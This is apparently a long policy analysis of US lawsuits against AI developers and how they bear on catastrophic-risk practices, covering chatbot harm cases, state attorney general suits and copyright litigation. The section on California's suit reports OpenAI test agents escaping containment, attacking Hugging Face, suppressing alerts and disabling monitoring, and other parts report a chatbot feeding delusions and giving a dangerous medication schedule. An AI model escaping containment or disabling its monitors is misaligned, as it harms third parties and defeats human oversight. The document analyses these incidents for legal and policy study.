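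OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments by early December 2026.

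These suits bear more directly on catastrophic risk than the suicide cases do, because a pathogen attack would also involve a user who commits a crime and victims who may never have used the product. If courts decide that a developer cannot foresee its users' crimes, the developer could escape liability for a mass-casualty event even if it could afford the damages.

A developer would find that defence harder to use for biological weapons than for a shooting. Frontier developers test whether their models can help make such weapons, so they can hardly claim that they did not foresee the misuse. A plaintiff would still have to show that the developer should have done more and that the attack would have failed without the model's help.

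In a federal case in San Francisco, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit in April 2026, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He rejected the argument that the family's earlier suit in state court was grounds for dismissal, and he did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

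### How many cases there are

There is no reliable national count of these suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits on October 14, after a dozen earlier ones in California's state courts. One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). With the two Florida suits and the Soelberg estate's federal case, OpenAI faces at least about 19 suits, and other lawyers have filed more.

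The claims now extend to medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. Their theory would not depend on emotional attachment to a chatbot and could apply to any model that gives confident advice on a dangerous subject.

### The social media verdict and settlement

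Litigation over social media is further along. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It awarded her about $6 million, half in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback because Section 230 would have protected the companies from claims about what other people posted.

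The verdict makes the chatbot suits more credible because it shows that jurors can blame a product's design for psychological harm to a young person, even when the defendants point to other causes. The dispute over causes will continue in later trials, and lawyers preparing for them have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. OpenAI's emphasis on Adam Raine's earlier history raises a similar question.

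But a jury's verdict binds no other court, and this one did not decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its words are protected speech. The $6 million award is also trivial for Meta and Google. The larger threat is the number of similar claims, with thousands in federal court alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). If 3,000 claims each produced the same award, the total would be $18 billion.

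Courts have also limited who can sue. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court rejected claims by four school districts over children's mental health. The districts had alleged negligence and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. The ruling suggests that hospitals and cities could struggle to recover the heavy costs they would bear after a large AI-enabled attack, because they would not be its direct victims.

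Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 shows that states can keep up a case against a very rich company for years, since dozens of them had sued Meta in October 2023. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may also have encouraged the states that sued OpenAI this October, making many similar claims. It tells us less about the law, because a settlement is not a court's finding that a company broke the law and sets no precedent for AI.

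### What the companies changed after the suits

Both Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after families sued.

| Date | Company | Change | Preceding events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-up referrals to a suicide helpline, clearer disclaimers and a notice after long sessions | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued days earlier |
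| November 2025 | Character.AI | No more open-ended chats for users under 18 | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing and proposed ban |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI | Published plans for better crisis safeguards | The Raines sued the same day |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts to parents about possible self-harm | Raine suit and federal inquiry |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Model update to improve replies to people in distress | Raine suit and new California chatbot law |
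| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Seven more suits in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Same suits, most of them over GPT-4o |

The timing makes it more plausible that lawsuits caused some of these changes than others. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI could hardly have devised them in a few hours, so the suit and its publicity more likely affected when it announced the plans than whether it had begun the work. Earlier that month, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks and said it was working on better ways to detect distress.

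The parental controls are the strongest example. They arrived about a month after the suit and closely match part of what the Raines asked the court to order. But OpenAI was also under other pressure. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children. Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers that autumn after a Reuters investigation into what those rules allowed, which suggests that OpenAI might also have acted without the suit, though perhaps later.

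Character.AI's restriction on minors and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o have weaker links to litigation. Character.AI's restriction came more than a year after Garcia sued, and the company attributed it partly to questions from regulators. OpenAI gave low usage as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, and companies routinely retire old models.

Suits can also work indirectly, by persuading regulators to act. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* points out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware mentioned Adam's death in a letter to OpenAI, and that an FTC commissioner recounted his story in a statement on the agency's orders. The Center advised the Raines' lawyers and has an interest in presenting the case as influential, but the letter and the statement do support the connection. The suits probably sped up protections for teenagers and helped make them a political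 priority, though the dates alone cannot show that the companies would otherwise have done nothing.

### Whether the suits reach catastrophic-risk practices

None of the changes in the table concerns biological weapons, the security of model weights or the containment of agents. Supporters of litigation could reply that it has wider effects through the evidence it uncovers and the duties courts establish.

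Much of that evidence comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Chambers notes that companies can face extensive discovery into internal testing and risk assessments even in cases they win. In a chatbot case, those records could reveal a lot about how a developer handles more serious dangers.

The Raine family alleges that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's release to beat a Google announcement by a day, and that this compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* also quotes an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks before each release, that the process was "squeezed". Documents about that decision would concern tests for dangerous capabilities as well as tests for self-harm. If rushed releases led to costly lawsuits,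 a developer might allow more time for both.

Discovery, however, is a poor substitute for the reporting duties in a safety statute. Courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end the process before anything becomes public. Plaintiffs' lawyers also look for evidence about their clients' injuries rather than the most dangerous weakness in a developer's laboratory. Public testimony has been similarly narrow. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified about harm to children at a Senate hearing in September 2025, and the FTC's orders that month concerned the same subject.

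New duties of care could carry over more easily to weapons-related misuse. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test of single prompts, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. A model that refuses one question about a pathogen might also answer after repeated questions. If courts came to expect developers to test models in long conversations, the same method could improve tests for weapons-related misuse.

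A duty to act on internal warnings would also be useful. OpenAI allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages without intervening, and it failed to stop the Hugging Face attack in time. The two cases are alike in that the company could observe its system but did not respond adequately. However, a court could require a better response to self-harm warnings without mentioning agents, and a developer could then improve that monitoring system and leave the one for agents unchanged.

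The Raines seek age verification, parental consent, automatic endings to conversations about suicide, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor, among other remedies. The audits would be a serious obligation, but they would check only compliance with the court's order on protecting users.

Some people worry that such cases may draw safety staff away from work on catastrophic risks. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for its October 2025 update, which shows that consumer safety can require substantial effort. But clinicians would not otherwise be securing model weights, so consulting them does not in itself weaken that work. Engineers, computing power and managers' attention are easier to move from catastrophic risks to consumer safety. Without figures on how OpenAI divides these resources between the two, outsiders cannot tell whether the suits have reduced its work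 on catastrophic risks or increased its total spending on safety.

For now, the chatbot suits matter a great deal for the safety of vulnerable users but little for catastrophic risk. The Florida State University cases could change that if a court holds that developers owe a duty to the victims of their users' crimes. Meanwhile, Iowa's suit against OpenAI, one of the eight that states filed in October, includes a separate claim about how the company tests agents.

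## Suits by state attorneys general

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, usually elected, who can sue companies on behalf of the public. By early December 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI: Florida in June, eight others in October and California in November. Most of their claims are about ChatGPT's effects on its users. But California's suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models, which is much more relevant to catastrophic risk.

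### How a state's suit differs from a private one

A state attorney general can sue without an injured client. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they have lost money or property. In November 2026, four advocacy groups used the law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over escaped agents, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups will have to prove a loss of their own, but the attorney general would not, which matters for break-ins that the victims never notice.

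States can also demand documents before they sue, while a family must file a complaint first. In June 2026, 42 states sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. It covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

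In August, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter faulting it for not confirming that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI about its oversight and safeguards under a statute on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

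The remedy can differ too. Private plaintiffs may ask a court to make a company change how it works, as Adam Raine's parents have, but they can drop that demand in exchange for money. An attorney general has no individual client to compensate and can insist on an injunction, a court order requiring the company to do something or stop doing it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out of many experiments, so safety in those experiments depends on the test environment and the people monitoring it. The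 state alleges that the environment was flawed and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs for weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone does not show how many of the agents reached an outside system or did damage, and Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details needed to find out.

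The unfair competition claim concerns both deception and unsafe conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely watched environments, but it allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework calls for (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Deception is probably easier to prove, because a judge can compare what the company promised with what it did without deciding how much containment is enough.

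In its public nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. It wants the court to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, meaning remove the danger. Because California's nuisance statute dates from 1872 and the state brought no separate claim under S.B. 53, its new AI safety law, the suit fully qualifies as a substitute for pressure from AI-specific regulation.

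Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company can resist a subpoena until a judge enforces it, so the suit is partly another way to get the documents he requested.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. OpenAI also said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's discovery of its own incidents supports the point about other labs, but a failing is not necessarily excused because it is common. In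 1932 Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, held that tugs without radios were unseaworthy even though few tug owners supplied them. The new safeguards are a better answer to the suit, because a judge may see less need for an injunction if OpenAI has already fixed the problem.

The case could also make other developers see publishing safety problems as dangerous, because it uses OpenAI's own findings against the company. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The state can answer that a company would be worse off if it hid such findings and a court then forced it to disclose them,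 but that depends on a court actually ordering disclosure.

### What the penalties could amount to

California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The figures below for agents and attacks come from Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that OpenAI misled a million Californians.

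| One violation is | Number | One defendant pays | Two defendants pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| An agent that used the message board | 1,200 | $3 million | $6 million |
| A hostile action during the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| A Californian misled about safety | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

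Penalties for deception can grow very large when courts count each deceptive communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which the trial judge had calculated at $1,250 per communication. Penalties for the break-in itself would be small for OpenAI. Its planned share sale could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek, and $88 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. OpenAI therefore faces far larger potential penalties for what it told the public about its containment than for the containment failure. One easy way to reduce that risk is to promise less.

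The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI was not yet selling the experimental models that escaped.

An injunction could do much more. A judge might require OpenAI to keep test machines off the internet, have staff respond to alerts within minutes, and let an outside monitor inspect the results. OpenAI would have to follow these catastrophic-risk practices before the next accident, whether or not it could pay for the damage, so an injunction would have some force in the mass-casualty case, where the threat of damages is weakest. An injunction would also last longer than a voluntary measure. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1, but it could not end an injunction on its own, and disobeying one could put it in contempt of court.

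However, the injunction would bind only OpenAI. Its competitors could keep testing as before unless they feared similar injunctions, and OpenAI could fairly complain that it alone bore the burden.

### The Florida suit and the eight October suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in the complaint: four for unfair or deceptive trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and wants Altman to pay personally for harm it attributes to his recklessness. Personal liability could influence an executive even when a fine would be too small to have much effect on the company.

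In August, OpenAI was trying to keep the case in federal court and away from a state jury, according to AInauten's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Disputes over which court should hear a case can take months before anyone examines the facts.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix noted that the states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so OpenAI cannot expect relief from one party alone. Because the suits are separate, a loss for Kansas would not end Montana's case.

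| Suit | Claims about consumers | Claims about dangerous development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | ChatGPT's safety for users, help with violence, addiction, children's data | Releasing products too quickly, despite experts' warnings |
| Eight states, October 2026 | False assurances of safety, dangerous medical advice, emotional manipulation, children's data | Rogue agents as supporting evidence; a separate count on agent testing in Iowa only |
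| California, November 2026 | Misleading users about safeguards | Testing dangerous models without adequate containment or monitoring |

OpenAI could satisfy most of the claims in the middle column with better age checks, more careful marketing and a less flattering chatbot. Character.AI could do the same in Kentucky's suit against it, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* treats as a model for other states. Florida's allegations about rushed releases could lead to the disclosure of documents on dangerous-capability tests, but the orders the state seeks are about ChatGPT users. Iowa's extra count is the only part of the October suits that would clearly give OpenAI a reason to contain its agents better.

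### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could put pressure on OpenAI before any of these suits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and states supervise nonprofits to make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. When OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, it needed the two states not to object. It abandoned its first plan after talks with the two offices, which were also pressing it on chatbot safety by September 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

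The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's revised restructuring plan go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. Delaware's terms kept the nonprofit in control of the new company and required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. They also preserved a safety committee that can stop a model's release. California signed its own binding agreement, with security commitments that include a committee review of each model, according to a POLITICO account relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

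These conditions are highly relevant to safety, because a committee that can block a release is itself a practice for managing catastrophic risk. They also took effect without a trial. But they were in place in July 2026 and did not prevent the break-in, because the agents escaped during testing, before a power to block releases could help. The states also cannot easily repeat the bargain with other developers, since Google, Meta and Anthropic are not nonprofits and need no such permission to change their structure.

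### Public nuisance in tobacco, opioid and gun cases

States have won a great deal of money with public nuisance claims, but they have often lost when judges ruled on the theory itself. Mississippi was the first state to sue the tobacco companies, in 1994, to recover what it had spent treating smokers. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years, accepted limits on advertising and made millions of internal documents public. Nuisance was only one of several claims, and a federal judge in Texas had dismissed it from that state's case in 1997.

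Opioid suits also led drug makers, distributors and pharmacies to agree to pay more than $50 billion in total. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Ohio's Supreme Court blocked two counties' nuisance claims against pharmacies in 2024.

Cities that sued gun makers had little success. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claim in 2004, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry broad immunity from suits over crimes committed with its products. AI developers could ask Congress for similar protection.

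A common objection in these cases was that the manufacturer no longer controlled the product when it did harm. Florida will face that objection because it applies nuisance law to a chatbot that millions of people use in their own ways. California is in a stronger position because OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own research environment, so the case looks more like one against a factory that leaks fumes. California's courts have also been relatively receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017, an appeals court there upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous.

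Bonta still has to show that the danger affects a considerable number of people and that there is something left to abate. Hugging Face is a single company, which is one reason the 80 other losses of control matter so much to his case.

### Whether courts should set technical standards

Critics call this kind of lawsuit regulation through litigation. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002) that the tobacco settlement amounted to a tax that no legislature had passed. Another objection is that courts are poorly suited to regulating AI. A judge hears about one company's past accident from two opposing sides, and may order a containment method that is out of date by the time the appeals end. An elected attorney general also has reason to pick famous defendants and popular causes. The many claims about children and few about containment are consistent with that concern.

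Defenders can reply that a court can require a result, such as keeping agents under test off outside systems, and leave the design of the safeguards to OpenAI. It can also appoint an expert monitor, or approve terms that the company's own engineers helped to negotiate. There is a precedent in the opioid settlements, in which three large drug distributors agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse to track where their pills were going. Bonta's office is also hiring AI specialists, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

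The reply is convincing for basic failures, such as not noticing for days that hundreds of agents are attacking another company. A non-expert can see that OpenAI should have caught that sooner. The reply is less convincing for questions on which researchers disagree, such as how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to test at all. A court could hold OpenAI to its own published answer, but OpenAI can rewrite that answer at any time.

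## Copyright suits and why they bear little on safety

Anthropic has agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books, about 17 times the $88 million that California might win if a court penalised OpenAI for every hostile action in the Hugging Face attack. A developer can avoid a similar bill by buying books instead of pirating them, but that would not help it contain an agent.

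Copyright suits could cost AI developers a great deal of money, but nearly all the pressure they create is to change how developers acquire and use other people's work. By late August 2026, copyright owners had brought 138 suits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026).

### Fair use and the source of the copies

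Training a model on a book involves copying it several times. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic copied each book into a training set, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text into numbers that a model can process. He also accepted, for the sake of argument, that the finished model kept a compressed copy.

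Copying without permission is generally illegal, so developers rely on fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, and compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

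Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer, but he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model trained on biographies, for example, can produce endless new ones, which could ruin the market for the lesser-known originals. The 13 authors suing Meta lost because they offered no evidence of this effect. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering".

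How a company obtained its copies is a separate question. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, even those it had decided not to use for training. Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover that library, but that it did cover Anthropic's scans of the millions of printed books it later bought and cut apart, because each scan replaced a copy the company owned. Chhabria was more lenient towards piracy and treated Meta's downloads as part of the training they were meant for.

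### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

American law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages without proving loss. The minimum is normally $750 per work and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Anthropic settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). For that many books, the minimum comes to about $360 million and the wilful maximum to about $72 billion.

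Anthropic had reason to fear damages at the higher end. Alsup found that one of its founders had downloaded collections he knew were pirated, and that chief executive Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. A trial over the piracy was due to start in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) put the potential damages even higher, in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

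Anthropic is paying about $3,000 per book in the settlement, about 200 times the price of a $15 second-hand copy. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the whole sum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026, but some authors and publishers had opted out and are still suing.

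### Other cases up to December 2026

Piracy is also still at issue in *Kadrey*. Meta downloaded books with BitTorrent, which usually uploads pieces of a file to other people while downloading the rest. The authors suing Meta say it therefore distributed their books, and MLex reported that they also accuse it of helping others copy them. The judge will not hear arguments on the distribution claim until February 25, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). He has also made the authors wait to appeal his fair use ruling, so that the issue can reach the appeals court along with other cases in a "tidy package", as Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reported.

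The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, along with many others. The defendants have asked him to rule for them without a trial. In an October brief opposing them, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, argues that a market for training licences already exists and that knowing use of pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from a technology trade group on the other side, calls the litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the fair use question. Stein does not appear to have ruled by early December.

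Music publishers have sued Anthropic twice. In the older case, Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to a campaign site's summary of court filings (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At one hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the fair use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

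The newer suit seeks $3 billion (Law360, *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*). In early November, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

In the first federal appeals ruling on AI training, the court held that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, to train a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial work, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in the pending suits (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

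Courts in Germany and Britain reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training material. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and were therefore unlawful copies, and it held OpenAI liable for damages. A week earlier, London's High Court had largely rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against the image-generator company Stability AI, reasoning that Stability's model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

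### The cheapest responses

Developers have four fairly cheap ways to reduce their exposure to these suits, and none requires much work on catastrophic risk.

| Response | Example | Closest catastrophic-risk practice | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on books | None | None |
| Lawful purchase | Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books | None | None |
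| Output filters | Anthropic screens Claude's replies for copied text | Dangerous-capability tests | Some shared methods |
| Deletion of pirated copies | Anthropic must destroy its pirated files | Security of model weights | Very little |

Output filters are where copyright suits come closest to bearing on safety. Meta trained its Llama models not to recite books, and its expert then tried to defeat that training with prompts designed to extract the text. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Researchers use similar prompts to test whether a model will reveal dangerous knowledge. But a company can check replies for copied lyrics against a list of songs, whereas no list exists of every way to make a pathogen more dangerous.

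Copyright filters can also help plaintiffs in other cases. Adam Raine's parents, for example, use them to argue that OpenAI had a safer design available. But copyright owners have no reason to ask for protections against self-harm.

*Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (Twin Cities News Talk, 2026) reported that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but doing so does not remove anything its models have already learned. Leaving hazardous biology papers out of a future model's training data could be a safeguard. But copyright owners sue over works because they own them, whether the work is a novel or a virology paper.

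The Munich ruling might incidentally discourage companies from publishing model weights, a practice that bears on catastrophic risk. If a model's weights contain copies of songs, a company that publishes the weights is distributing those songs, which gives it a legal reason to keep the model private. But the company could more easily train the model not to memorise lyrics and then publish it.

Paying for training data does not make an agent that breaks out of a test any easier to contain, and a model trained on licensed data could still help someone release a pathogen.

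### Whether copyright could slow AI development

People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome copyright suits simply because they cost developers money. If developers had to pay for all their training data, they might train fewer or smaller models, and safety researchers would have more time.

The known sums in copyright cases are too small to stop AI development. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and the $100 million it considered spending on book licences is about 0.02% of the lower figure. Even paying out $1.5 billion a year for the decade would take only about 3% of it. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same month that it agreed to its copyright settlement. Judge Chhabria called the idea that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous", because companies that need the works will find a way to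 pay for them.

Developers also have substitutes for some of the copyrighted material. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. In the lyrics case, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), Anthropic says it does not particularly need the songs, and the publishers reply that this undermines its fair use defence.

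The difficulty of getting permission is a better argument than the price. Meta's talks with publishers went badly because individual authors usually held the training rights, no organisation could license them collectively, and only one publisher proposed a price. About two-thirds of the training data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If fair use did not cover web pages, a developer might need permission from millions of owners, which would take a long time to get whatever the budget.

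No American court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training or destroy a model over copyright. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while their case continued. She found the request too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*. Chhabria expects that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence. Most owners of web pages have never registered a copyright, so they could not claim the statutory damages that made *Bartz* so expensive.

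Even if copyright suits did slow AI development, the slowdown would have little to do with how risky a developer's work is. A licence costs the same whether or not the developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities, and a large developer can afford it more easily than a small one.

### Disclosure and legal expertise

Copyright suits do reveal information about training data, which could help outsiders judge what a model is likely to know. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over internal messages about training datasets the company had deleted, according to Law360 (2025). Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's book collection comes from Judge Alsup's order.

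But such information about training data goes mainly to the opposing lawyers, who want to know whether it includes their clients' works. Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet of the data it had used for various models, then took the spreadsheet back, and the case settled without a trial. EU law goes further by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content.

The suits also give companies a reason to disclose less. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source of training data, and writers relied on this when they sued the company. Meta's paper on Llama 2, released later that year, did not name the model's training sources. Competition may explain some of that secrecy, but a lawyer who had read the complaint would have been unlikely to recommend naming them.

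Another argument is that copyright cases prepare lawyers to bring safety cases later by teaching them how developers build models and which records to demand. There is some evidence of overlap, since Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing authors against Meta, also helps lead the federal litigation over social media addiction.

The financial incentives for safety suits are weaker. Martínez-Olguín awarded the authors' lawyers more than $101 million in *Bartz*, where every book supported nearly the same claim and nobody had to prove a loss. In suits over a break-in or a death, lawyers have to prove what caused the harm in each case. A firm that wanted to repeat its success in *Bartz* would probably look for another case about pirated books.

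### Whether copyright draws resources away from safety

Some people worry that copyright suits take money and legal attention away from safety. Most of the litigation does involve copyright. The AI Beacon (2026), a tracking site with no named author, counted 49 suits against OpenAI up to about April 2026, of which 34 included copyright claims and only four were California cases over defective design or wrongful death.

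These numbers are not evidence that copyright suits displace safety suits. Novelists and newspapers sue to protect their income, and without a copyright claim they would not sue over containment instead. Grieving families and state attorneys general have found lawyers despite the many copyright suits. Copyright and safety work are more likely to compete inside the companies, where the same legal department may have to answer copyright subpoenas and review safety reports.

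The settlement's cost is a more serious concern. With $1.5 billion, Anthropic could have employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million a year each for five years. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have done so, or whether the money came from safety work, computing power or investors. Anthropic could also have avoided the cost by buying every book on the settlement list, for about $7 million at $15 a copy.

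## When insurers make the insured safer

Liability insurers pay when a customer loses a lawsuit, so they sometimes insist on precautions. Anthropic might have bought its books from the start if an insurer had insisted on it. But an insured company has less reason to avoid losses, and scholars disagree about whether insurance makes companies safer overall.

### From liability to precautions

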